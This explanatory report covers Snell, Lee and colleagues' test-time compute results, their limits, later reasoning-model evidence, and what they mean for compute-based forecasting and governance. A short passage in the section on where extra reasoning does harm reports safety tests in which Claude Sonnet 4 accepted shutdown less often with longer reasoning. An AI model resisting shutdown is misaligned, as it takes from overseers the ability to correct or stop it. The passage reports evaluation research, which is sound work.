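# What Jaehoon Lee's Test-Time Compute Results Mean for AI Forecasting and Governance

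## What Lee and his co-authors measured in 2024

Test-time compute, also called inference compute, is the computation a trained AI model uses to produce an answer. A developer can increase it without retraining the model, for instance by having the model answer a question many times and keeping the best answer. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, August 2024) measured how far extra test-time compute can replace a larger model. For the same total computation, a small language model with extra test-time compute was more accurate than a model about 14 times larger on some questions, under some assumptions about how much use a model will get.

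The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that processes and generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text. Training compute is the total FLOP used in pretraining and all later training. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training data, and generating text takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated. Pretraining a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP, while generating a 500-token answer takes about 10¹³ FLOP.

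Forecasters count FLOP because they can estimate the figure from hardware and training time, and because it has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. The AXRP podcast interview *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) covers the approach of Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the compute, data and algorithmic improvements behind AI systems and studies when each trend might end. FLOP is useful to lawmakers for a similar reason, since a developer can calculate a training run's total before anyone knows what the model can do, and a law can attach duties to models above a set figure. Both practices treat training compute as a stand-in for capability, and they become less accurate the more developers can get the same capability by using more compute at inference instead.

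### Lee's part in the work

Lee is the second of the paper's four authors. Charlie Snell of UC Berkeley, the first author, did the work during an internship at Google DeepMind. Kelvin Xu and Aviral Kumar shared the advising equally. The paper lists Lee at Google DeepMind, but he had left by the time it appeared. He writes on his website that he joined Anthropic in June 2024, after seven years at Google. He trained as a theoretical physicist, and his last work at Google DeepMind was on the science of pretraining. He also co-wrote *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, a paper on how a model's performance changes with its size and data.

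The four authors make no policy argument. They come closest to a forecast when they remark that their results hint at a future with less compute used in pretraining and more at inference. Lee appears to have made no public comment on what the work means for forecasting or governance, and others drew those implications. His employer, Anthropic, takes positions on regulation, including endorsing SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI developers, but these give no evidence of his own views.

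### Two ways to spend compute on an answer

Earlier results on inference compute conflicted. Some researchers reported gains from having models critique and redo their answers, while others found that this did little for mathematical reasoning. Snell and colleagues wanted a systematic comparison and used best-of-N as their baseline. In best-of-N, the model writes N independent answers, a verifier (a second model that scores answers for correctness) rates each one, and the highest-rated answer is selected. They used a weighted variant that adds up the scores of all attempts ending in the same final answer and picks the answer with the largest total.

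Their first method replaces independent attempts with a guided search, which needs a verifier that can score individual steps as well as finished solutions. They tried training the verifier on a public set of human step-by-step labels, but the result was too easy to exploit, probably because the labeled solutions came from a different model. So they generated labels automatically. They had the model continue from each step of a sample solution to the end 16 times, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer became that step's score. The verifier learned to predict this score, which estimates the chance of reaching the correct answer from that step.

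The search method is called beam search. With a budget of 16 and a beam width of 4, the model starts by writing 16 candidate first steps. The verifier scores them, and the procedure keeps the best four. The model then writes four different next steps for each of those four, making 16 again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete or 40 rounds have passed. Weighted best-of-N then picks among the finished answers. Lee and his co-authors also tried lookahead search, a version that uses more compute because the model writes a few steps further ahead before the verifier scores the current one. It generally did worse with the same amount of compute.

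More search did not always help. Beam search clearly beat best-of-N at small budgets, but lost most of its lead as the budget grew and often fell behind. This is probably because a strong search finds solutions that the verifier wrongly scores highly. Some of the selected solutions ended with repetitive, empty steps, and others were only one or two steps long. On easy questions, beam search got worse as the budget rose. On moderately hard ones it stayed ahead of best-of-N, and on the hardest ones no method made much progress.

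The other method changes the model that writes the answers. Asking an ordinary model to correct itself tends to fail on reasoning problems, so Lee and his co-authors fine-tuned one for the task, giving it a short course of further training. They sampled 64 answers to each training question and built sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one, choosing wrong answers whose text resembled the right one. This pushes the model to find and repair errors in its earlier attempts, whereas unrelated wrong answers would teach it to ignore them and start again. In use, the model writes an answer and revises it repeatedly, with its latest four attempts in its input. Accuracy kept rising beyond the four revisions used in training. The model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones in the next revision, so a verifier or a majority vote over the whole chain chooses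 the final answer.

A model can use a budget of 128 attempts for one long chain of revisions, 128 independent attempts, or several medium-length chains. A single chain worked best on easy questions, since the first attempt was usually close and only needed repair. For harder questions, the best approach was a mixture of revisions and independent attempts, which gives the model some chance of starting from a different idea.

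### The setup and the fourfold gain

All the main experiments used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, and MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, with 12,000 questions for training and 500 for testing. Lee and his co-authors chose mathematics because they expected inference compute to help most where a model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty lies in drawing inferences from it. They also wanted a model that could solve some of the problems but far from all of them. Even with the largest compute budgets, its accuracy on the full test set stayed below 50%.

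Lee and his co-authors defined a question's difficulty relative to the model. They had PaLM 2-S* answer every test question 2,048 times, measured how often it was right, and sorted the questions by that rate into five bins of about 100 each. These bins predicted the usefulness of extra compute better than MATH's own difficulty ratings did. Because the correct answers aren't known in real use, they also built a second set of bins from the verifier's average score on the same 2,048 attempts.

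They then used half of the questions to choose the best method for each bin and budget, and tested those choices on the other half. They call this policy "compute-optimal" scaling. With revisions, it beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 attempts against 256. With search, it nearly matched best-of-N at a quarter of the compute, 16 attempts against 64. Bins based on the verifier's scores gave similar results, though for search part of the advantage faded at high budgets. The abstract puts the gain at "more than 4×", the body at up to 4 times, and the discussion at 2 to 4 times. "Up to four times" fits the reported experiments best. This figure compares ways of spending inference compute and doesn't measure how inference compares with pretraining.

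### The exchange rate between training and inference

For that comparison, Lee and his co-authors asked how a developer should use a larger total compute budget. Suppose a model has N parameters (a different N from the one in best-of-N), is pretrained on D_pre tokens, and will generate D_inf tokens over its lifetime if it answers each question once. By the rules of thumb above, pretraining compute is X = 6·N·D_pre and inference compute is Y = 2·N·D_inf.

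One option is a model with M times as many parameters and the same training data. Both costs scale with the number of parameters, so the total becomes M(X + Y). The alternative is to keep the small model and multiply its inference compute by some factor k, for a total of X + kY. Setting the totals equal gives

k = M + (M − 1)·X/Y.

The ratio X/Y is 3·D_pre/D_inf. Writing R for the inference load, D_inf/D_pre, turns the formula into

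k = M + 3(M − 1)/R.

The result depends heavily on R. When a model is lightly used, most of its lifetime compute goes to pretraining, so a developer who declines to train the larger model saves a lot of compute to spend on few answers. Heavy use shifts most of the compute to answers and divides the saving among many of them, so k falls toward M.

Snell and colleagues set M at about 14 and used three loads. For M = 14 the term 3(M − 1) is 39, so:

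- at R = 0.16, k = 14 + 39/0.16, or about 258;
- at R = 0.79, k = 14 + 39/0.79, or about 63;
- at R = 22, k = 14 + 39/22, or about 16.

For the same 10-billion-parameter model, pretrained on a trillion tokens, a load of 0.16 means 160 billion tokens of output, or about 320 million answers of 500 tokens each. The model 14 times larger would take about 8.8 × 10²³ FLOP to pretrain and run for that workload. The small model reaches the same total only if it uses 258 times its ordinary compute on every answer.

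When the two models use the same total compute, the small model uses more on each question because it needed less for pretraining. Although a single answer from the large model takes 14 times as much compute as one from the small model, the small model uses about 18 times the large model's compute per question at R = 0.16. The figure falls to about 4.5 times at R = 0.79, and the two are nearly level at R = 22. The small model's advantage under light use therefore depends on using much more compute per question.

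### Where the small model came out ahead

With light use, extra inference was a better use of compute than a larger model on the easy and middle bins (1 to 3) and sometimes on bin 4. With heavy use, or with mainly hard questions, the larger model was usually better. Extra inference compute barely helped on bin 5.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the paper's later version, quantifies this for three broader groups of questions. The table shows the results for the revision method. Each percentage is the small model's accuracy relative to the larger model's, so +20% would mean the small model got 60 answers right where the larger model got 50.

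| Inference load R (2024 version) | Extra inference compute for the small model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times | +21.6% | +27.8% | +11.8% |
| 0.79 | 63 times | +16.7% | +3.5% | −11.9% |
| 22 | 16 times | +5.4% | −24.3% | −37.2% |

Search against the verifier did less well, with results ranging from a 19.1% gain to a 52.9% loss. The 11.8% gain on hard questions under light use reflects a small absolute difference, because both models got few of those questions right.

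Lee and his co-authors concluded that the two kinds of compute are not "1-to-1 'exchangeable'". Inference compute can make up for less pretraining on questions within the small model's reach, or when the inference workload is light. On questions beyond its reach, more pretraining is likely to be more effective. This is probably because search and revision work by raising the odds that the model produces a right answer and the verifier picks it. If the model almost never produces a right answer in 2,048 attempts, the verifier rarely has one to pick.

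Training compute can be a misleading measure of capability. In the experiment, a model with a fourteenth of the pretraining compute could match or beat its larger relative on part of a mathematics test. Forecasters can't derive a general adjustment to a model's FLOP count from this result, because which model does better depends on the question and the workload.

### How far the design supports the claim

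Several design choices in the experiment favor the small model. Most importantly, only the small model gets extra inference compute. The larger model answers each question once, taking its most likely output, with no search, verifier or revision. A developer who had trained the larger model could give it extra inference compute too, and the experiment does not measure how far apart the two models would then be.

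The accounting leaves out the compute used to estimate difficulty. That estimate takes 2,048 attempts per question, eight times the maximum budget of 256 in the search experiments and about eight times the largest multiple in the table. Snell and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a practical system could reuse those attempts in the search itself or train a model to judge difficulty directly, but they tested neither idea. The comparison with the larger model also relies on difficulty bins that the authors built from the true answers, so the choice of method for the small model draws on information that no deployed system would have.

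The larger model has more parameters than the smaller one but was trained on no more data. Lee and his co-authors followed the practice of Meta's LLaMA models and left increasing parameters and data together to future work. If increasing both uses compute more efficiently, a 14-fold increase in pretraining compute would have produced a stronger model than the larger one they tested.

Lee and his co-authors also had to fine-tune both the verifier and the reviser for MATH, because even strong commercial models of the time lacked the skills to check and revise answers. This fine-tuning used negligible compute next to pretraining, so it barely changes the FLOP totals. But the 2024 result describes a small model with a specially trained verifier and reviser, whereas the reasoning models that followed learn to work at length as part of their ordinary training.

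Better techniques, on the other hand, could move the break-even point in the small model's favor. Lee and his co-authors called their own methods fairly naive, never combined tree search with revisions, and trained their verifier on only 12,000 questions. All of their results also come from one benchmark, in a subject where answers are easy to check.

### What changed in the conference version

In the 2025 version, for the machine-learning conference ICLR, the authors added "for Reasoning" to the title, which narrows the claim to the kind of task they had tested. They also added explicitly that it is unclear whether the findings extend beyond mathematics and other domains where answers are easy to verify.

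Some of the figures also differ. In 2024 Snell and colleagues counted the compute used to write answers but not the compute used to run the verifier on them. In 2025 they included the verifier by doubling inference compute to 4·N·D_inf, and the formula became k = M + 1.5(M − 1)/R. The three loads are now 0.08, 0.40 and 11, about half their earlier values, and the multiples are still about 258, 63 and 16. The experimental results have not changed, but each now applies to a workload half as heavy. A reader who takes R from one version and the formula from the other will be wrong by up to a factor of two.

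The new formula applies the doubled rate even to the larger model, which answers without a verifier. Applying the ordinary rate to the larger model would reduce the small model's allowance from about 16 times to about 9 under heavy use, but only from about 258 to about 251 under light use. This correction would weaken the small model mainly where it was already losing, so it would not change the overall pattern.

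Lee and his co-authors also checked whether the pattern depended on their particular model and verifier. In two other PaLM 2 models, the best search method varied with difficulty in broadly the same way. When they reversed a random 20% of the verifier's judgments, the small model could still beat the larger one on easy and medium questions under light use. When they replaced the verifier with a plain majority vote, the small model generally lost. However, a majority vote over answers from the fine-tuned revision model could beat the larger model on easy and medium questions without a verifier.

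## How reasoning models and later experiments tested the claim

The 2024 claim is that inference compute can replace model size on questions within a model's reach but does little for the hardest ones, and that the better choice between more inference compute and a larger model depends on the task and the inference load. The first new evidence came a month later, when OpenAI announced its model o1.

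o1 is a reasoning model. OpenAI trained it to write a long chain of thought, its working in words, before it answers. The training method was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Two charts in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) plot o1's accuracy on AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for US high-school students, against compute. One varies the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other the compute used to answer. Accuracy climbs steadily in both, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each further step along it multiplies the cost.

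o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 exams with one attempt at each, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, solved 12%. On MATH, the benchmark used in the 2024 paper, o1 scored 94.8% and GPT-4o scored 60.3%.

The charts confirm that accuracy can keep rising with inference compute. They don't show whether that compute can replace model size, because they cover only one model and OpenAI published no FLOP totals to compare with a larger model's.

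### From a separate verifier to trained reasoning

Snell and colleagues needed one fine-tuned model to score answers and another to revise them. They expected later models to pick up both skills in pretraining. OpenAI used reinforcement learning instead, and reports that o1 learned to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when the current one fails. *o1 a technical primer* describes this as implicit search, in which a single model explores and abandons approaches within its own text and no outside algorithm decides which one to continue. There is no public evidence that the 2024 paper led to o1, and OpenAI had probably done most of the work before the paper appeared.

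Selecting among many answers still improved o1's AIME score. A majority vote over 64 answers raised it to 83%, and ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%.

A programming contest showed how much a model's score can depend on the selector. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and used test cases and a learned scorer to choose 50. It scored 213 points, compared with about 156 if it had chosen at random. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362 points without any selection, above the gold-medal threshold, with the contest's own grader in effect serving as a perfect verifier. The model could evidently write better programs than its selector could identify with 50 submissions.

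### What o3 added

In December 2024 ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, tested a preview of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of grid puzzles that are easy for most people. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, using about 172 times as much compute for the higher score. GPT-4o had scored 5%.

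The token counts show that the model used the extra compute to make more attempts of about the same length. It produced 33.5 million tokens over 100 puzzles in the smaller run and 5.7 billion in the larger one, which is about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both. The additional attempts removed about half of the remaining failures.

Only the increase from 75.7% to 87.5% is between runs of the same model. The much larger gap between GPT-4o and o3 reflects both new training and longer reasoning. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version without that training to compare it with.

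The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the preview, with less inference compute available and no direct training on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, compared with the preview's 87.5%. The drop can't be attributed to compute alone, because the model and its training had also changed. Still, a forecast of what customers would get from "o3" based on the preview's score would have been far too high.

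### Small models against large ones

*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) is the most direct replication, using open models and larger differences in model size. With a well-chosen inference method, a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. A 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 on both MATH-500 and AIME. The best method again varied with the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. These findings make it unlikely that the 2024 result was specific to Google's PaLM 2 models. However, the evidence still comes from mathematics problems with checkable answers, and comparing models from different developers doesn't hold training data and methods constant as the 2024 experiment did.

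Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, repaired two weaknesses in the original design. They varied the amount of training data along with model size, and they gave large and small models the same inference budget. Their starting point was the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from its N parameters and D training tokens. In practice it recommends about 20 tokens per parameter. Roberts and colleagues added a term for k, the number of answers sampled per question:

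L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ.

E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the other constants come from fitting the formula to trained models. Training compute is again 6·N·D, and sampling takes 2·N·k FLOP per token position. If both budgets are fixed, a smaller N leaves room for more data and more samples. The best choice is the combination of N, D and k with the lowest L.

They fitted this formula, and a second one that predicts accuracy directly, to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both formulas, the best models were much smaller and trained on far more data than under the Chinchilla rule. When they compared actual models with equal budgets, the small ones did better on all eight tasks. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model scored 49.9%, compared with 27.3% for a conventionally trained model of 455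 million. The budgets imply that the small model was trained on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and had 27 attempts at each question, while the larger one was trained on about 9 billion and had two attempts. The advantage remained after fine-tuning, though the ideal amount of extra data shrank somewhat.

Roberts and colleagues scored models by pass@k, which favors repeated sampling because it counts a question as solved if any of the k answers is right. If each answer has a 10% chance of being right, pass@27 is 1 − 0.9²⁷, or about 94%. A user without a reliable verifier would still have to find the right answer among the 27. The tasks were also simple, and the winning model scored only 0.14% on one of them. The paper's recommendations for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP extrapolate more than five orders of magnitude beyond its largest run.

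The result favors small models but not small training runs, because both models in each comparison used the same amount of training compute. Counting training FLOP would therefore not distinguish the two models.

### Pretraining and the hardest questions

If reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning from a weak base model, pretraining would matter much less than the 2024 results suggest. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on chess, where a computer can check every move and small models can learn to play. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only if it found every move of the solution. The main comparison covered four model sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, and many splits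 of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy throughout, but only slightly when the model was weakly pretrained. When total compute was small, the best split put nearly all of it into pretraining. As total compute grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. A model's pretraining loss closely predicted its accuracy after reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more data gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter language model, so reasoning training still depends on pretraining at these scales.

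On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. For the larger models, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts barely changed. These results fit the 2024 finding that methods for choosing among a model's answers work poorly when right answers are very rare, but they also show that training can sometimes make such answers more common.

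ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the earlier puzzles, gave a similar result on the hardest questions. The released o3 scored 1.9% at its low setting and 2.9% at medium, for about twice the cost. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in a public competition later in 2025 scored 24% on a separate hidden set of puzzles. It describes the year's main theme as the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate program for a single puzzle. Different ways of using inference compute can therefore solve different questions, but the competition entries were also different systems from o3, so we can't credit the improvement to the loop alone.

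By 2026, AI systems were solving problems much harder than those in a high-school competition. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in model usage.

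This need not contradict the finding that extra inference compute barely helps on the hardest questions, because that finding defined difficulty by how often a particular model succeeds. A problem that is hard for cryptographers and hopeless for a 2024 model could be within reach of a much stronger one. Mythos Preview had better training and a human collaborator as well as a large inference budget. We also can't tell from a single success how often the same effort would fail.

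To isolate the effect of inference compute, someone would have to run the same model on the same problem many times at budgets of, say, $100, $10,000 and $100,000, then repeat the test with a weaker model. If the weaker model still failed at $100,000, the base model would be the main explanation for the stronger model's success. The HAWK result shows that long runs can succeed on very hard problems when the model is strong enough, but it doesn't show that an older model would have found the attack with $100,000 of compute.

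### Where extra reasoning helps little or does harm

The third part of the claim, that the choice depends on the task, has the broadest support. The 64-answer vote that added nine points to o1's score on AIME added less than one on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science (77.3% to 78.0%). Voting can't correct an error that the model makes most of the time, and such errors may be more common when a question depends on a fact the model doesn't know.

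Longer reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to produce this effect. One task describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements and asks how many fruits there are, and the answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost perfect with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distracting statements, the open model DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30%.

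The DeepSeek figure comes from a test in which Gema and colleagues did not tell the model how long to reason. They sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest, which controlled for question difficulty. ARC Prize's analysis of o3 found that slower responses were more often wrong, but it lacked that control, and harder puzzles probably caused both the delay and the errors.

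Models made different errors on other tasks. When several models predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led them to rely less on study hours, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this. On logic puzzles with many interlocking clues, models often tested too many hypotheses and second-guessed sound deductions in their longest answers.

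The harm depended on the model as well as the task. OpenAI's o3 was fairly stable on the counting questions with mathematical distractors, and it improved with more reasoning in one test that used irrelevant computer code. Gema and colleagues also found that accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high with extended reasoning. Their results show that more inference compute can do harm, but not how often it does so in ordinary use, because the questions were designed to mislead.

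Reasoning length can also affect safety test results. On questions about being switched off, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning budget grew, while o3's share rose slightly. Most of the other safety tests showed little or no clear trend. A developer who tests a model only with short reasoning could still miss such a change.

Stronger models have not removed the differences between tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. This is likely because a chain of thought works with what the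 model has already extracted from the image, so if the model has misread the picture, further reasoning starts from the wrong facts.

Researchers have done less direct testing of the role of inference load. Roberts and colleagues set one budget for training and another for each answer, so their calculation leaves out the total number of answers. But the effect of load follows largely from arithmetic, and the o3 preview shows how quickly the cost rises. ARC Prize estimated the 1,024-sample setting at $4,560 per puzzle, about 900 times the roughly $5 it had paid people to solve one. If the six-sample setting counts as ordinary use, the 2024 formula implies that a developer who forgoes a 14-times-larger model can use 172 times the compute on every answer, within the same total compute, only if R is about 0.25 or lower. Budgets of that size make sense for a few valuable problems, such as finding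 a flaw in a signature scheme, long before they make sense for a chatbot with millions of users.

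## How to use the result in a capability forecast

Forecasts based on compute usually start from the growth of training compute and convert it into capability. Because of the 2024 result, they also need a term for inference compute. The 2024 exchange-rate formula can't provide that term, because it only gives how much inference compute a developer can use within a fixed total, not how capable the model becomes. A forecaster therefore needs a separate way to convert inference compute into capability, and then has to judge whether developers can repeat the gain.

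### The training-compute trend

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over three years, fourfold annual growth multiplies compute by 64, and sixfold annual growth multiplies it by 216.

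The fivefold rate matches Epoch AI's earlier figure for 2020 to 2024, so total training compute shows no sign of falling. But a single rate for the whole period can hide a recent change, and this one combines later training with pretraining, which Lee and his co-authors suggested might shrink.

GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model, according to a 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on AI governance, points to a chart from the Grok 4 launch which suggests that reinforcement learning took about as much of this compute as pretraining did.

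The lull in pretraining growth may be temporary. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the news site Transformer, attributes it to a shortage of chips and the discovery of more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch AI's researchers expected growth to resume with GPT-6.

Growth in training compute could slow again around 2027. Epoch AI estimates that training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year and will reach about nine months, the longest worthwhile duration, around then. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips. A reasonable baseline is therefore fivefold growth (0.7 orders of magnitude) a year, with a slower case from 2027.

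### Adding inference compute

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, proposes a rule of thumb for adding inference:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference.

Suppose a new model has the same pretraining as an old one but uses 100 times as much compute on each task. That is two orders of magnitude, which the rule converts to 1.4 orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. Since 10^1.4 is about 25, the change counts as about 25 times as much pretraining compute, or about two years of growth at the fivefold annual rate.

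One source for the rule is *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself and searches through possible moves before choosing one. Jones varied the size of this search from 1 to 512 positions. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed search compute to be cut by a factor of about 15 at the same playing strength. Fifteen is about 1.18 orders of magnitude, so one order of magnitude of inference compute was worth about 0.85 orders of magnitude of training compute.

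Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training, and suggests that search can substitute for training because it has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across all of them. Playing Hex is very different from language modelling, though. The rules of Hex are exact, and the largest models in the experiment were trained with about 10¹⁷ FLOP, some five billion times less than Grok 4.

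The other source, *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), compares several techniques. When a model samples many answers and filters them, about 1.5 orders of magnitude of extra inference replace one of training, a rate of 0.67. Across techniques, saving one order of magnitude of training takes roughly one to two of inference, so the rate ranges from about 0.5 to 1, which includes Ord's 0.7. A 100-fold increase in inference therefore counts as 10 to 100 times more pretraining, and a forecast should include the whole range.

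A later comparison of models on GPQA Diamond gives a similar rate. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP needed about 1.6 million inference tokens to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, which needed 111,300. MIRI calls this a gap of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but a factor of 14 is closer to 1.2. The comparison counts tokens, and a smaller model uses less compute per token, so the exchange would look somewhat better in FLOP.

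### Where the conversion fails

The rule measures both kinds of compute in orders of magnitude, so it already allows for logarithmic returns. Costs still rise exponentially, as Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). On many reasoning benchmarks, raising inference compute 100-fold raises a model's score from about 20% to about 80%. If an answer costs $1 at 20%, it costs about $10 at 50% and $100 at 80%. A forecaster who extends the straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis is assuming that someone will pay ten times more for each further 30 percentage points.

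The gains from a method also plateau. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute gave frontier models much larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the researchers used only 12 of the problems. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. Under Ord's rule, that 625-fold increase would count as about 90 times more pretraining.

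The point at which extra inference stops helping depends on the model. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in the study, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving earlier than their successors. Newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. Gains from using fewer tokens were less consistent. A formula that adds pretraining and inference doesn't capture this, because better training makes extra inference more valuable. It also gives no meaningful result for tasks the older model can't solve with any amount of inference.

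How the model's answers are checked matters too. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, repeated sampling can replace three orders of magnitude of training compute with six of inference compute when answers are easy to check. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, quotes research in its review of capability metrics which found that, without automatic verification, majority votes and learned scorers level off after a few hundred samples.

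A single rate for all tasks will be wrong for many of them. About 10% of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* showed essentially no gain from reasoning, including one on identifying where a photograph was taken. If a forecaster has a measured curve of score against inference compute for the task, its slope should replace the 0.7. The forecast should also state a budget per task, because the model's capability has no single value while the curve is still rising.

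### Whether developers can repeat the gain

A gain from spending more on inference may happen only once. If a model improves because its users pay 30 times more per answer, another gain of the same kind requires another increase in spending. The dispute over reasoning models is about how much of their improvement came this way.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that an ordinary model would have needed around 10 times as much pretraining to match its reasoning counterpart, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. They fitted a curve of benchmark score against training compute for earlier models, then found the compute at which the curve reached the reasoning model's score. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they credited about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer reasoning. They assumed that its base was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet,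 which Anthropic has not confirmed.

Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) used the same pair of models but compared them at equal output length. Even with extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so part of what Ho and Berg had credited to training came from longer answers. Ord drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it. He counted that gap as the gain from training and the rise along the line as the gain from inference.

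| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The two estimates also divide the gain in different units, with Ho and Berg using equivalent training compute and Ord using percentage points. Neither shows what the older model would have scored with 30 times as many tokens and no reasoning training. Reinforcement learning taught the model to use the extra length, so Ord's 82% is better read as the share of the gain that users get only by paying for extra tokens in each answer.

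Ord's conversion rule fits Ho and Berg's total fairly well. Reasoning up to 30 times longer is an increase of about 1.5 orders of magnitude, which the rule converts to 11 times more pretraining, close to their central estimate of 10. This is only weak support for the rule because their range is so wide, and their total also includes the gain from training.

Ord doubts that developers can get the next gain from more training instead. From OpenAI's charts for o1, he estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times more compute to match the effect of 100 times more inference. Early increases added little to total compute because reinforcement learning started as a tiny share of training. Once it uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the evidence thin,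 since OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and notes that one improved training algorithm more than doubled the slope in smaller experiments. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore too uncertain to use as a fixed input to a forecast.

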